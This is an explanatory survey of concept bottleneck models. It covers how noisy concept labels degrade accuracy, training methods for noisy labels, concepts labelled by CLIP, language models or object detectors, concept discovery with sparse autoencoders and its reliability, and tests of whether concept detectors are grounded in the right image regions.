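Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by flipping each concept label in the CUB and AwA2 training data with a fixed probability. They then trained a standard bottleneck model on this data, training the detector and the label predictor separately.

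| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | CUB task accuracy with all concepts corrected | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

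On CUB, 40% label noise lowered concept accuracy by 11 points and task accuracy by 70 points. Someone who saw only the concept accuracy would think the model still worked fairly well. Wrong species labels did much less harm than wrong concept labels, since flipping the concept labels alone was almost as harmful as flipping both.

AwA2 held up better until the noise reached 40%. It has about 750 photographs per class, compared with about 60 in CUB, so random mistakes are more likely to cancel out. Its 50 kinds of animal are probably also easier to tell apart than CUB's 200 kinds of bird.

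### Why small concept errors become large task errors

With 112 concepts, an accuracy of 96.5% means about four wrong concepts per photograph, and 85.4% means about sixteen. Similar sparrows may differ in only a few concepts, so sixteen errors can easily cause one species to be mistaken for another.

Skirzyński and colleagues give a stricter example, a model that checks Sudoku grids. A grid is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are correct, and each of these is a concept. If the model gets each concept wrong with probability ε, independently of the rest, it rejects a valid grid with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^27. That is 24% when ε is 1% and 56% when ε is 3%. When the researchers made the digits harder to read, accuracy on each concept fell by only a few percentage points, but the share of grids with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

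The errors are also concentrated in a minority of concepts. Park and colleagues called a concept susceptible if noise reduced its accuracy by more than the average for all 112 concepts, and about 23% were susceptible. Some concepts will always lose more than the average, so the size of the gap between susceptible concepts and the rest matters more than the existence of a susceptible group. At 40% noise, the detector was right about susceptible concepts 39.6% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, and about the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer were all susceptible.

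Park and colleagues suspect that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and they also point to rarity. If a concept appears in one photograph in ten and 40% of the labels are flipped, 42% of photographs carry the label, but only one in seven of those shows the concept. A detector that learns little from such labels may predict "absent" most of the time. It would then be right about the many features a species lacks and wrong about the few it has, which are the ones that identify the bird. This would explain both the 39.6% and the 98.6%, though it is a guess.

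Mistakes on heavily weighted concepts also do more harm. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing the whole list of concept scores with a typical list for each class and picking the class with the closest match. This rule worked better than a weighted sum when the researchers corrupted a trained model's scores, presumably because no single concept could dominate the result.

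Noise also damages the label predictor's weights. With clean training labels, a user who corrects every concept gets the right species 99.8% of the time. After training with 40% noise, the same corrections give only 53.1%, which is below the clean model's accuracy without any corrections. Since every concept value is right after correction, the remaining errors must come from the label predictor, which also learned from flipped labels. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was among the most influential concepts in the clean model, but under heavy noise its weight fell almost to zero, while irrelevant concepts gained large weights. A more complex label predictor with two layers was slightly less accurate than the linear one at every noise level tested.

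Training both parts together shifts the damage from task accuracy towards concept accuracy. At 40% noise, a jointly trained model still named the right species 50.1% of the time, but its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. The detector had learned scores that helped to identify the bird but matched the intended concepts less closely. On AwA2, the joint model kept a task accuracy of 81.7% with a concept accuracy of 57.4%. A developer who checked only the answers would hardly notice that the explanations had become nearly worthless. Three newer designs had the same weakness, and their concept accuracy on CUB fell from about 95% to between 60% and 62%.

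### Real mistakes are not random flips

Random flips are easy to control, but they don't resemble the mistakes annotators make. Most concepts are absent from any given bird, so flipping 40% of the labels gives each photograph dozens of features that the bird lacks, including several colours for the same wing. An annotator choosing from a list of colours is more likely to pick a similar shade. Park and colleagues simulated errors closer to this by scrambling labels only within groups such as wing colour. The overall pattern was similar to that for random flips, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise.

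Random errors are also unusually easy to repair. In this experiment, all photographs of a species started with the same labels, and the training set has about 30 photographs per species. At 20% noise, a new majority vote across each species' photographs would have left only one or two labels in ten thousand wrong. A vote doesn't correct errors that many annotators make in the same way, even with more photographs.

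Systematic errors are also harder to notice. Park and colleagues could see the damage because they knew the original labels. But if most workers call rufous bellies red, the test labels contain the same mistake as the training labels, and a detector that learns the mistake will be scored as correct. The experiments probably exaggerate the harm from ordinary carelessness, but they provide little evidence about systematic errors.

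Penaloza and colleagues made the noise depend on the workers' confidence, which CUB records on a scale from 1 to 4. They flipped 10% of the labels with the highest rating, 20% of those with the next, and so on up to 40% of those with the lowest. This places errors more realistically, although the flips are still random within each level of confidence. The task accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck model fell only from 75.3% to 73.3%, but the probability that it scored a photograph with a concept above one without it fell more, from 0.937 to 0.876.

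### Training with wrong labels

Park and colleagues recommend an existing training method called sharpness-aware minimization. Before each update, it shifts the network's weights a small distance in the direction that increases the error fastest, then computes the update at that point. This favours weights for which the error stays low even under the worst small shift. The researchers show that, for a simplified detector, the method also discourages large activations and large final weights, which limits how much the network fits wrong labels.

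The gains are modest. Task accuracy on CUB rose from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It rose even more with clean labels, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for noise. It helped susceptible concepts most, raising their accuracy by about four points at both noise levels.

Correcting concepts after training helped more, provided that the user started with the concepts the model was least sure of (those with scores closest to 0.5). At 20% noise, correcting five random concepts raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five most uncertain raised it to 71.2%. Sharpness-aware training combined with correcting the ten most uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 85.1%. At 40% noise, the same combination reached only 12.4%.

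Penaloza and colleagues changed the training objective instead. The usual objective pushes the detector towards the given label every time. Theirs is based on methods that train language models on human preferences. The detector samples a guess from its current probabilities. If the guess matches the label, the detector isn't updated. If it differs, training raises the probability of the label relative to the guess. When the detector gives the label a probability p, the push towards the label has size 1 − p under the usual objective and averages (1 − p)² under the new one.

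The researchers prove that a wrong label distorts this update less than it distorts the usual one. This is limited reassurance, because (1 − p)² is never larger than 1 − p, so correct labels also have less effect. Suppose the detector gives a correct label a probability of 0.9 and a wrong label 0.1. Their effects are 0.1 and 0.9 under the usual update, and 0.01 and 0.81 under the new one. The wrong label has less effect than before, but that effect is now 81 times the correct label's instead of nine times.

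The experiments are stronger evidence for the new objective. With the confidence-based noise, it raised task accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3% and the concept measure from 0.876 to 0.913. Without added noise, it also raised task accuracy on CUB from 75.3% to 80.0%. On CelebA, task accuracy rose from 28.3% to 31.0%, but the concept measure fell from 0.873 to 0.857.

### Labelling only part of the data

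A cheaper option is to leave some labels out. The simplest way to train on such data, which Skirzyński and colleagues build into their test datasets, is to skip the missing labels when computing the error. This works best if the gaps are random. Suppose 10% of images show a concept, and annotators skip the label in 75% of those images but only 25% of the others. The concept then appears in 3.6% of the labelled images, so the detector will learn to treat it as rarer than it is. The gaps in the knee X-rays were not random either, because they occurred in the healthier patients.

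When some concept labels are missing, concepts that tend to occur together can help fill the gaps. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Seokhun Park (2026) describes each image as a mixture of typical profiles, such as "black wings and a black body". Each known concept makes the profiles that fit it more probable, and these profiles predict the unknown concepts. In his example, three in four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without earrings. The formula for the probability of an image's labels leaves out any unlabelled concept, so the model can still learn from the rest. With full labels on CUB, this design reached a task accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 67.5% for a standard bottleneck model with soft concepts.

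Users can also supply concept labels after the model is in use, since every correction they make is a new label. Penaloza and colleagues simulated this by training a model on a quarter of CUB and then updating its detector with concept labels for the rest, but no species labels. With the basic version of their objective, the model did worse with labels for all the concepts than with labels for half of them. They think the detector drifted away from the scores the label predictor had learned to use. When they penalised the detector for moving too far from its earlier version, the extra labels became useful.

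## Can concepts be obtained without human labels?

Researchers can avoid paying people for concept labels by using other AI models to write the concept list and label the images, or by searching a trained model's activations for recurring patterns and naming them afterwards. Both methods cost far less than human labelling, but the names may fit less well.

### Labels from a language model and CLIP

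CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and the similarity between their outputs can serve as a rough concept score, as it does in U-ACE. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used such scores to turn a trained backbone into a concept bottleneck model:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.
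2. Filters remove phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names, near-duplicates, and concepts that no training image matches well according to CLIP.
3. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept.
4. A new linear layer learns to reproduce those scores from the backbone's features. The researchers drop any concept that it reproduces poorly.
5. A linear label predictor learns the classes from the concept scores, with a penalty that leaves 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

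Step 4 needs a measure of how well the new layer's scores for a concept match CLIP's. The researchers rescale both sets of scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every value, and take the cosine similarity. Cubing turns 3 into 27 but leaves 1 unchanged, so the images that show the concept most clearly count the most.

| Dataset | Concepts | Ordinary network | Label-free model |
|---|---|---|---|
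| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% |

The label-free model was the first concept bottleneck model to work at the scale of ImageNet, and building one took between a few minutes and 20 hours on one graphics processor. Part of the lost accuracy comes from the sparse label predictor. With an equally sparse last layer, the ordinary network was more accurate than the label-free model on CUB and ImageNet but less accurate on the other three datasets.

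Two related designs rely on CLIP more directly. Post hoc concept bottleneck models, the kind that Schmalwasser and colleagues studied, compute concept scores with either concept activation vectors, which need labelled examples, or CLIP's text encoder, which works only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder. On CIFAR-100, the models reached 43.2% with concept activation vectors and 56.0% with CLIP's text encoder. In language-in-a-bottle models (LaBo), a language model writes many descriptive phrases, an optimisation procedure picks a subset, and the label predictor takes CLIP's similarity scores directly as input.

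The same method works in specialist fields if a suitable version of CLIP exists. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest X-rays. GPT-4o proposes the concepts, a CLIP model trained on medical images scores them, and clustering then divides each concept's scores into "present" and "absent". The procedure was needed because the X-ray dataset has no concept labels, which also means there are no expert labels to check the result against.

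Language models also propose concepts that no photograph can show. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found "loud music" and "location" among the label-free model's concepts. In a shortened LaBo explanation of one bird photograph, the concept "closely related to the goldfinch" contributed most. On CUB, 23% of the label-free model's top five reasons were absences such as "NOT a red crest on the head", which tell a reader little about why the bird is one species rather than another.

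### Adding an object detector

Srivastava and colleagues replaced CLIP's scores with the output of Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around whatever matches a phrase. For each training image, the detector searches for the concepts that a language model listed for the image's class. A concept counts as present if the detector finds it with a confidence above 0.15. The researchers drop concepts that the detector never finds, which removes many of the non-visual ones. They also create extra training images by cropping to a single box, such as the one around a beak, and labeling the crop with that concept alone, so that the concept layer depends less on the surroundings. On CUB, only 0.6% of this model's top reasons were the absence of a concept.

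However, the labels depend on the class as well as the picture. Suppose the language model lists "red crest" for the cardinal but omits it for a woodpecker that also has one. The detector never searches the woodpecker photographs for a red crest, so they are all labelled "absent". A concept layer can then score well by recognising cardinals, much as it can with CUB's majority-vote labels.

A newer version removes the fixed list of classes. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one concept layer on CLIP's image encoder and another on its text encoder. The text layer turns a class name or caption into scores for the same concepts. To compare a picture with a class name, the model sets negative scores to zero, multiplies the two scores for each concept, and adds up the largest products. A user can therefore add a class by typing its name, without training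 a new label predictor. With five concepts per prediction, the model averaged 71.1% accuracy on four benchmarks, 2.5 points above VLG-CBM. It was 3.9 points less accurate than ordinary CLIP when trained on the target dataset, and 9.8 points less accurate on datasets it hadn't been trained on.

### Why meaningless concepts can give accurate answers

Schmalwasser and colleagues classified CIFAR-100 images almost as accurately with random directions as with real concepts. This is possible because a linear label predictor can undo the random mixing of features. Suppose a backbone outputs two features, z₁ and z₂, and a random concept layer mixes them into a = z₁ + 2z₂ and b = 3z₁ − z₂. Neither a nor b means anything, but (a + 2b)/7 equals z₁ and (3a − b)/7 equals z₂, so the predictor can still use the original features.

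Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this. Take any linear classifier that works directly on the backbone's d features, and try to imitate it using k random concepts instead. The average squared error is at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Here w is the classifier's weight vector and λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. For a backbone with 512 features, 256 random concepts halve the bound and 512 reduce the error to zero. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts on a backbone with 2,048 features, so a label predictor free to use all the concepts could match any linear classifier on the backbone, even if every concept were random.

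The proof assumes that the label predictor can use every concept, so the researchers propose limiting how many it uses. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the number of nonzero weights in the label predictor divided by the number of classes. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, which also keeps the concepts few enough for a person to read. The table shows task accuracy at an NEC of 5 and includes an untrained, random concept layer for comparison.

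| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | Label-free | LaBo | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 44.8% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 24.3% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 42.0% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | – | 73.2% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.9% | 53.5% | – | 75.8% |

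With CLIP as the backbone, random concepts do much worse than VLG-CBM's, so the limit seems to work. In the last row, however, five random concepts per species gave 68.9%, well above the label-free model's named concepts and not far below the original network's 76.7%. That backbone had already learned to separate the 200 species, so the label predictor could probably pick, for each species, the five of 512 random directions in which its photographs happened to stand out. Even with a short list, accuracy is good evidence about the concepts only if random ones do badly on the same backbone.

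The limit also makes explanations short enough to show nearly in full. People often shorten a long explanation to its five largest terms, which can leave out much of what determined the prediction. When the researchers kept only the five largest weights per species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions on CUB changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but this was nearly guaranteed because it had only about five weights per species to begin with.

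### Machine labels compared with expert labels

Checking whether the concepts themselves are right requires comparing them with human labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) did this in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, using three datasets that already had such labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of coloured objects, with 42 concepts, and the task is to say whether a picture shows a red pill. The CelebA task is to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes, and the CUB task is to name the species from the usual 112 concepts. Every model received the experts' list of concept names, so only the source of the labels differed.

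The researchers first checked the labels for precision, the share of "present" labels that are correct, and recall, the share of concepts actually present that the labels include. The third labeller, LLaVA, is a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers asked it about each concept in turn.

| Labeller | Shapes3d precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | CUB precision / recall |
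|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Surprisingly, the labellers did best on bird plumage and worst on plain coloured shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect this is because computer-generated scenes differ too much from the photographs these models learned from. The figure for Grounding DINO on CUB is uncertain, since Srivastava and colleagues measured a precision of only 0.72, with a recall of 0.97. The two teams may have prompted the detector or averaged the results differently.

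They then trained a bottleneck model on each kind of label. The task score is F1, which combines precision and recall. The concept score is based on how often a model ranks a picture with the concept above one without it.

| Model | Shapes3d task / concepts | CelebA task / concepts | CUB task / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
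| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Random guessing would normally give a concept score of 0.5, and it is unlikely that so many models would rank pictures worse than chance. The scores may have been rescaled, so comparing the models with one another is safer than relying on any single score.

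On CUB, the label-free model identified species almost as well as the model with expert labels, but its concept score was 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the expert-labelled model. On CelebA, all three published machine-labelled designs beat the expert-labelled model at the task, although their concepts were much worse. A user who corrects one of these concepts may not improve the answer, because the label predictor learned from the faulty scores. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the backbone. LaBo's poor result on CUB is consistent with this, since it was the only model without a backbone trained on birds.

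Restricting the designs to expert concept names also lowered their task accuracy below the originally reported figures. The original evaluations used lists written by language models, some with as many as ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues think longer lists let through more information about the class, whether or not the concepts mean anything, as one would expect from the random-concept proof.

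These results apply to the labellers tested, which are small by current standards. Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of the computing power they require. A stronger model would probably recognise a red pill, so the low scores on Shapes3d are probably not a permanent limit. VLG-CBM's results on CUB are encouraging because its labels were good and its concept score of 0.79 was by far the best among the machine-labelled models.

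### Finding concepts in the activations

A list of concepts written in advance can't include a pattern nobody thought of. Discovery methods start from the trained model instead. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) review several such methods for images in *VisionLogic*, and most of them differ mainly in how they define a concept.

ACE (automatic concept-based explanations) cuts a class's photographs into segments and runs each segment through the network. It then uses k-means clustering to group segments with similar activations, and treats each cluster as a concept. For zebras, one cluster might hold patches of striped coat and another patches of grass. TCAV then measures how much each concept matters to the network's prediction of that class. Each segment belongs to only one cluster, which is a problem when it shows both stripes and grass.

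**A part that can be added.** ICE (invertible concept-based explanations) and CRAFT allow mixtures. They collect the activations of many image regions in a table A and approximate it as

A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a region contains. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation because no entry of U or W may be below zero. For example, the activations (4, 2, 6) could be two parts of (2, 1, 0) plus two parts of (0, 0, 3). Because the parts cannot cancel each other out, they tend to resemble things in the picture. CRAFT can also split a concept that mixes several things by repeating the factorisation in an earlier layer. It measures each concept's importance by varying the amount of that concept and recording how the output changes.

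Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) represents each concept as a subspace that can span several directions, which suits objects such as car wheels that look different from each angle. It groups activations that lie near the same subspace, then splits every activation into one part per concept and a remainder that no concept covers. If the model's last layer is linear, the contributions of the concept parts and the remainder, plus the layer's constant, add up exactly to the class score. The size of the remainder's contribution shows how much the concepts leave unexplained.

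**An entry in a large dictionary.** A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on another model's activations. From an activation vector x, it computes feature activations z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Sparse autoencoders are the most common method for finding concepts in language models without human labels. They reconstruct a model's activations as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which keeps most of them at zero. The dictionary often has 32 times as many directions as the activations have dimensions, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This may be because models store more concepts than they have neurons.

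None of these methods names the concepts it finds. With ACE, a person can name a concept by looking at the patches in its cluster. A dictionary with tens of thousands of features has to be named automatically. A language model is given the passages where a feature is most active and generates a description, which is then tested on whether it predicts where the feature will be active in other passages. Discover-then-name models name image features automatically by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and using CLIP's text encoder to find the closest word for each feature. The features then become the concepts of a bottleneck model, but nobody can choose them in advance.

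Some patterns have no good name, and *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to keep a text classifier from learning them. The classifier learns 20 concepts, each of which highlights certain words. GPT-4o describes each concept from its ten clearest examples, and a smaller model uses the description to highlight words in 100 new examples. Training then penalises differences between the two sets of highlights, with more weight on the concepts that matter most to the classifier. The classifier was about as accurate as ordinary text classifiers. But the concepts that are easy for GPT-4o to describe aren't necessarily the ones that would best explain an existing model.

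A good name for a feature also doesn't show which part of a picture the feature depends on, or whether it matters. Geng and colleagues object that the evidence for discovered concepts is often only correlational. They blur regions of an image until an internal feature switches off, then take those regions as the visual evidence for the feature. They also found that common features can contribute little to predictions. In one image class, a feature was active in 78% of the pictures but was among the few needed to reproduce the prediction in only 10%.

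### Do sparse autoencoders find the same concepts twice?

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders that started from different random weights learned substantially different features from the same data. If an autoencoder's dictionary listed the concepts a model really uses, retraining the autoencoder should produce roughly the same list.

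To test whether more data makes features more consistent between runs, Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). They then paired each feature of a smaller run with at most one feature of the largest. For one common design, only 2% of features had a close match at 5 million tokens, compared with 29% at 50 million. Yet even the smallest run reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest, so reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether a particular feature would appear again.

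The researchers also proved that runs with different amounts of data will eventually agree under certain conditions. One is that the training objective has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its entries. This condition may not hold in practice. Other work they describe found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in subspaces that do reappear. In that case, each run finds the same region of the activation space but divides it up differently. The features would still help show what information is there, but an explanation that relies on a specific feature would be less dependable.

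*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the right features when those features are already known. The researchers built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another design recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK's result shows that this version of the problem was solvable, so the failures there were due to the methods.

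For real language models, the researchers compared trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. One kept its dictionary directions fixed at random values, another did the same with the weights that detect features, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted feature activity, against 0.90 for full training. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's output.

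The word "random" slightly overstates this result. The third version required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still allows a learned component of up to 0.6 at right angles to it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, that is enough to make a direction respond strongly to a concept. Even the version with a fixed dictionary learned when to activate each entry. Still, an interpretability score of 0.90 is poor evidence of a discovery when a mostly random dictionary scores 0.87, though the experiment doesn't establish that trained features are meaningless.

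### Sparse autoencoders against simple labelled directions

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features discovered by autoencoders with directions learned from labelled examples. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two versions of the language model Gemma 2. The concepts came from automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features, so each concept was supposed to have a matching feature. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages containing each concept, and the supervised methods learned each one from 144 passages, half with the concept and half without.

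The simplest method, difference in means, averages the activations for each half and subtracts one average from the other:

w = mean(with concept) − mean(without concept).

The method detects the concept in a new passage by measuring how far the activations point along w. It steers the model towards the concept by adding a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. Another language model then gives the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The detection score is again the probability of ranking a passage with the concept above one without it.

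| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model directly | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts, without any activations | 0.914 | – |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
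| LoRA (retraining with a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |

Much of the autoencoders' trouble with detection came from how their features were described. Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of its description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature usually existed under a different label. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual words and miss broader ideas. But choosing features that detected concepts better didn't improve steering. The linear classifier also had nearly the best detection score in the table but the worst steering score. As with concept activation vectors, a direction can identify a concept accurately without having much effect on the output.

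The supervised methods were also inexpensive, since each passage cost less than $0.00006 to generate and the training examples for one concept cost less than a cent. The examples required no human labels, but someone had to know which concept to ask for. An autoencoder can still suggest concepts that nobody would have thought to test.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels also make autoencoders useful for steering. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of words in each post at which it was active and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. After removing rare tags and features with little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best pairs. On several of the websites, these features steered about as well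 as the LoRA result from AxBench, but not as well as prompting. Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made little difference, so features that matched a topic well usually also affected the text.

This is a fair defence of the best features but a weaker defence of the whole dictionary. The LoRA result was an average over AxBench's concepts, while the autoencoder features were selected for common topics and strong matches. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics, which suggests they were easier. The method also depends on tags that people wrote, so it no longer avoids human labels.

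The table below compares the three sources of concepts.

| | Human labels | Machine labels | Discovered concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | About 330,000 questions for CUB; specialists' time for medical images | Up to 20 hours on one graphics processor for a label-free model; no human labelling | No labels needed to find them; up to 500 million tokens in the autoencoder studies, plus the work of naming |
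| **Control over meaning** | High: people choose the concepts and decide which examples show them | Partial: people or a language model choose the names, but another model decides which examples fit | Low: the method finds the patterns first, and someone has to name them afterwards |
| **Known failures** | Careless and shared mistakes; missing labels; one set of labels for a whole species | Concepts that can't be seen; poor labels for unfamiliar images; labels that depend on the class; accurate answers from wrong concepts | Different features in each run; rare concepts missed; misleading names; good scores from partly random dictionaries |

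## Does a concept detector respond to the concept it is named after?

A concept label usually records that an image contains a feature, such as a bird's red wings, but not where the feature is, so training rewards a detector for using anything in the image that predicts the label. If red wings and black beaks always occur together in the training photographs, the detector for "red wings" can learn to respond to black beaks. Its scores would be accurate even though they depended on the beak instead of the wings.

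Suppose the training photographs show only two kinds of bird, and the "red wings" detector has learned to respond to the beak:

| Bird | In the training data | Detector's answer for "red wings" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wings, black beak | yes | present | yes |
| Brown wings, yellow beak | yes | absent | yes |
| Red wings, yellow beak | no | absent | no |
| Brown wings, black beak | no | present | no |

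The detector gets all 200 photographs right when tested on 100 of each of the two familiar birds. If we add 100 photographs of each of the two new combinations, it gets all of those wrong, so its score falls to 200 out of 400, no better than chance. A detector that had learned the wings would get every photograph right in both tests. But researchers normally test on photographs from the collection they trained on, which contains only the familiar birds, so the two detectors would score the same.

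Weaker correlations can have the same effect if there are enough of them. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, show that a detector can predict a concept purely from other concepts with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)^s,

where s is the number of clues, each clue appears in at least a share β of the images, and each is wrong about the concept at most a share α of the time. With ten clues that each appear in 30% of images and are wrong 2% of the time, the limit is 4.8%. This is optimistic, because (1 − β)^s is the chance that no clue appears, and it only holds if the clues appear independently of one another. Still, a detector could plausibly get a bird's tail colour right without using the tail.

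### Checking where the heatmap falls

One way to test grounding is to make a heatmap for a concept score instead of a class score and compare it with the region that people outlined for the concept. The energy pointing game computes

EPG = (sum of positive heatmap values inside the region) / (sum of all positive heatmap values).

If the heatmap's positive values for "red wings" add up to 50 and 20 of that falls on the wings, the score is 0.4. A heatmap spread evenly over the picture gets a score equal to the fraction of the picture that the region covers. A score of 0.1 is therefore poor for a wing that fills a tenth of the picture, but quite good for an eye, which fills much less of it.

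Alshami and colleagues found low scores for all the models they tested, and also showed that the score depends heavily on the heatmap method. A standard bottleneck model on CUB scored 0.280 with Grad-CAM, 0.652 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.219 with a method that multiplies each pixel by its derivative. The ranking of models also changed, with one design coming last of six under both versions of Grad-CAM but tying for first under the third method.

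Guided Grad-CAM gave every model its highest score on all three datasets. This is little reason to prefer it, since it is one of the methods whose maps didn't change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights. It may score well just by tracing the bird's outline. An earlier measure, the concept trustworthiness score from *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), also relies on Grad-CAM and similar methods for models that can't locate concepts themselves.

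Even a perfect heatmap would not reveal some failures. A detector for "striped wings" that responds to the wings' colour would look correct on the heatmap, because the stripes and the colour are in the same place.

### Changing parts that shouldn't matter

Raman and colleagues changed the image and measured how far the concept score moved, instead of using heatmaps. They started with pictures of one to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The shapes were independent, so none gave information about another. The detectors identified every shape correctly. The researchers then searched for the pixel changes outside a shape's region that moved that shape's score the most. These changes moved the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers.

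Optimised changes are a very harsh test, because carefully optimised noise can fool most image classifiers and hardly ever occurs in real photographs. The same design did much better when the researchers covered whole shapes instead. A seven-layer detector's score moved by the full 1.0 under optimised changes, but by only 0.052 when they covered a different shape and by 0.500 when they covered the shape it was supposed to detect. With the right shape hidden, even a well-grounded detector can only guess, so its score should move by about 0.5.

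Real photographs gave worse results. On CUB, covering the body part that a concept refers to changed the concept's score by 0.113, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. On COCO, which has everyday scenes where the concepts are objects, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. In one example, the researchers blacked out a bird's tail and the predicted tail colour stayed the same. Filling the covered area with average colours instead of black made little difference.

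It is worrying that these changes hardly depended on which body part the researchers covered. CUB's labels probably contribute, because they are assigned to whole species and include body parts that are hidden in the image. The small size of the changes is not a problem in itself. Most of CUB's concepts are absent from any given bird, and a detector for red tails should not start to respond when a tail of another color is covered.

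A patch of solid colour is also unlike anything in the training data, and Alshami and colleagues avoided masking tests because masking can introduce such artefacts. Raman and colleagues instead compared pairs of real images with the same concept value and recorded the largest difference in score. This test measures consistency more than grounding, because two photographs of red wings may differ in the wings themselves, for example if the wings in one are in shadow.

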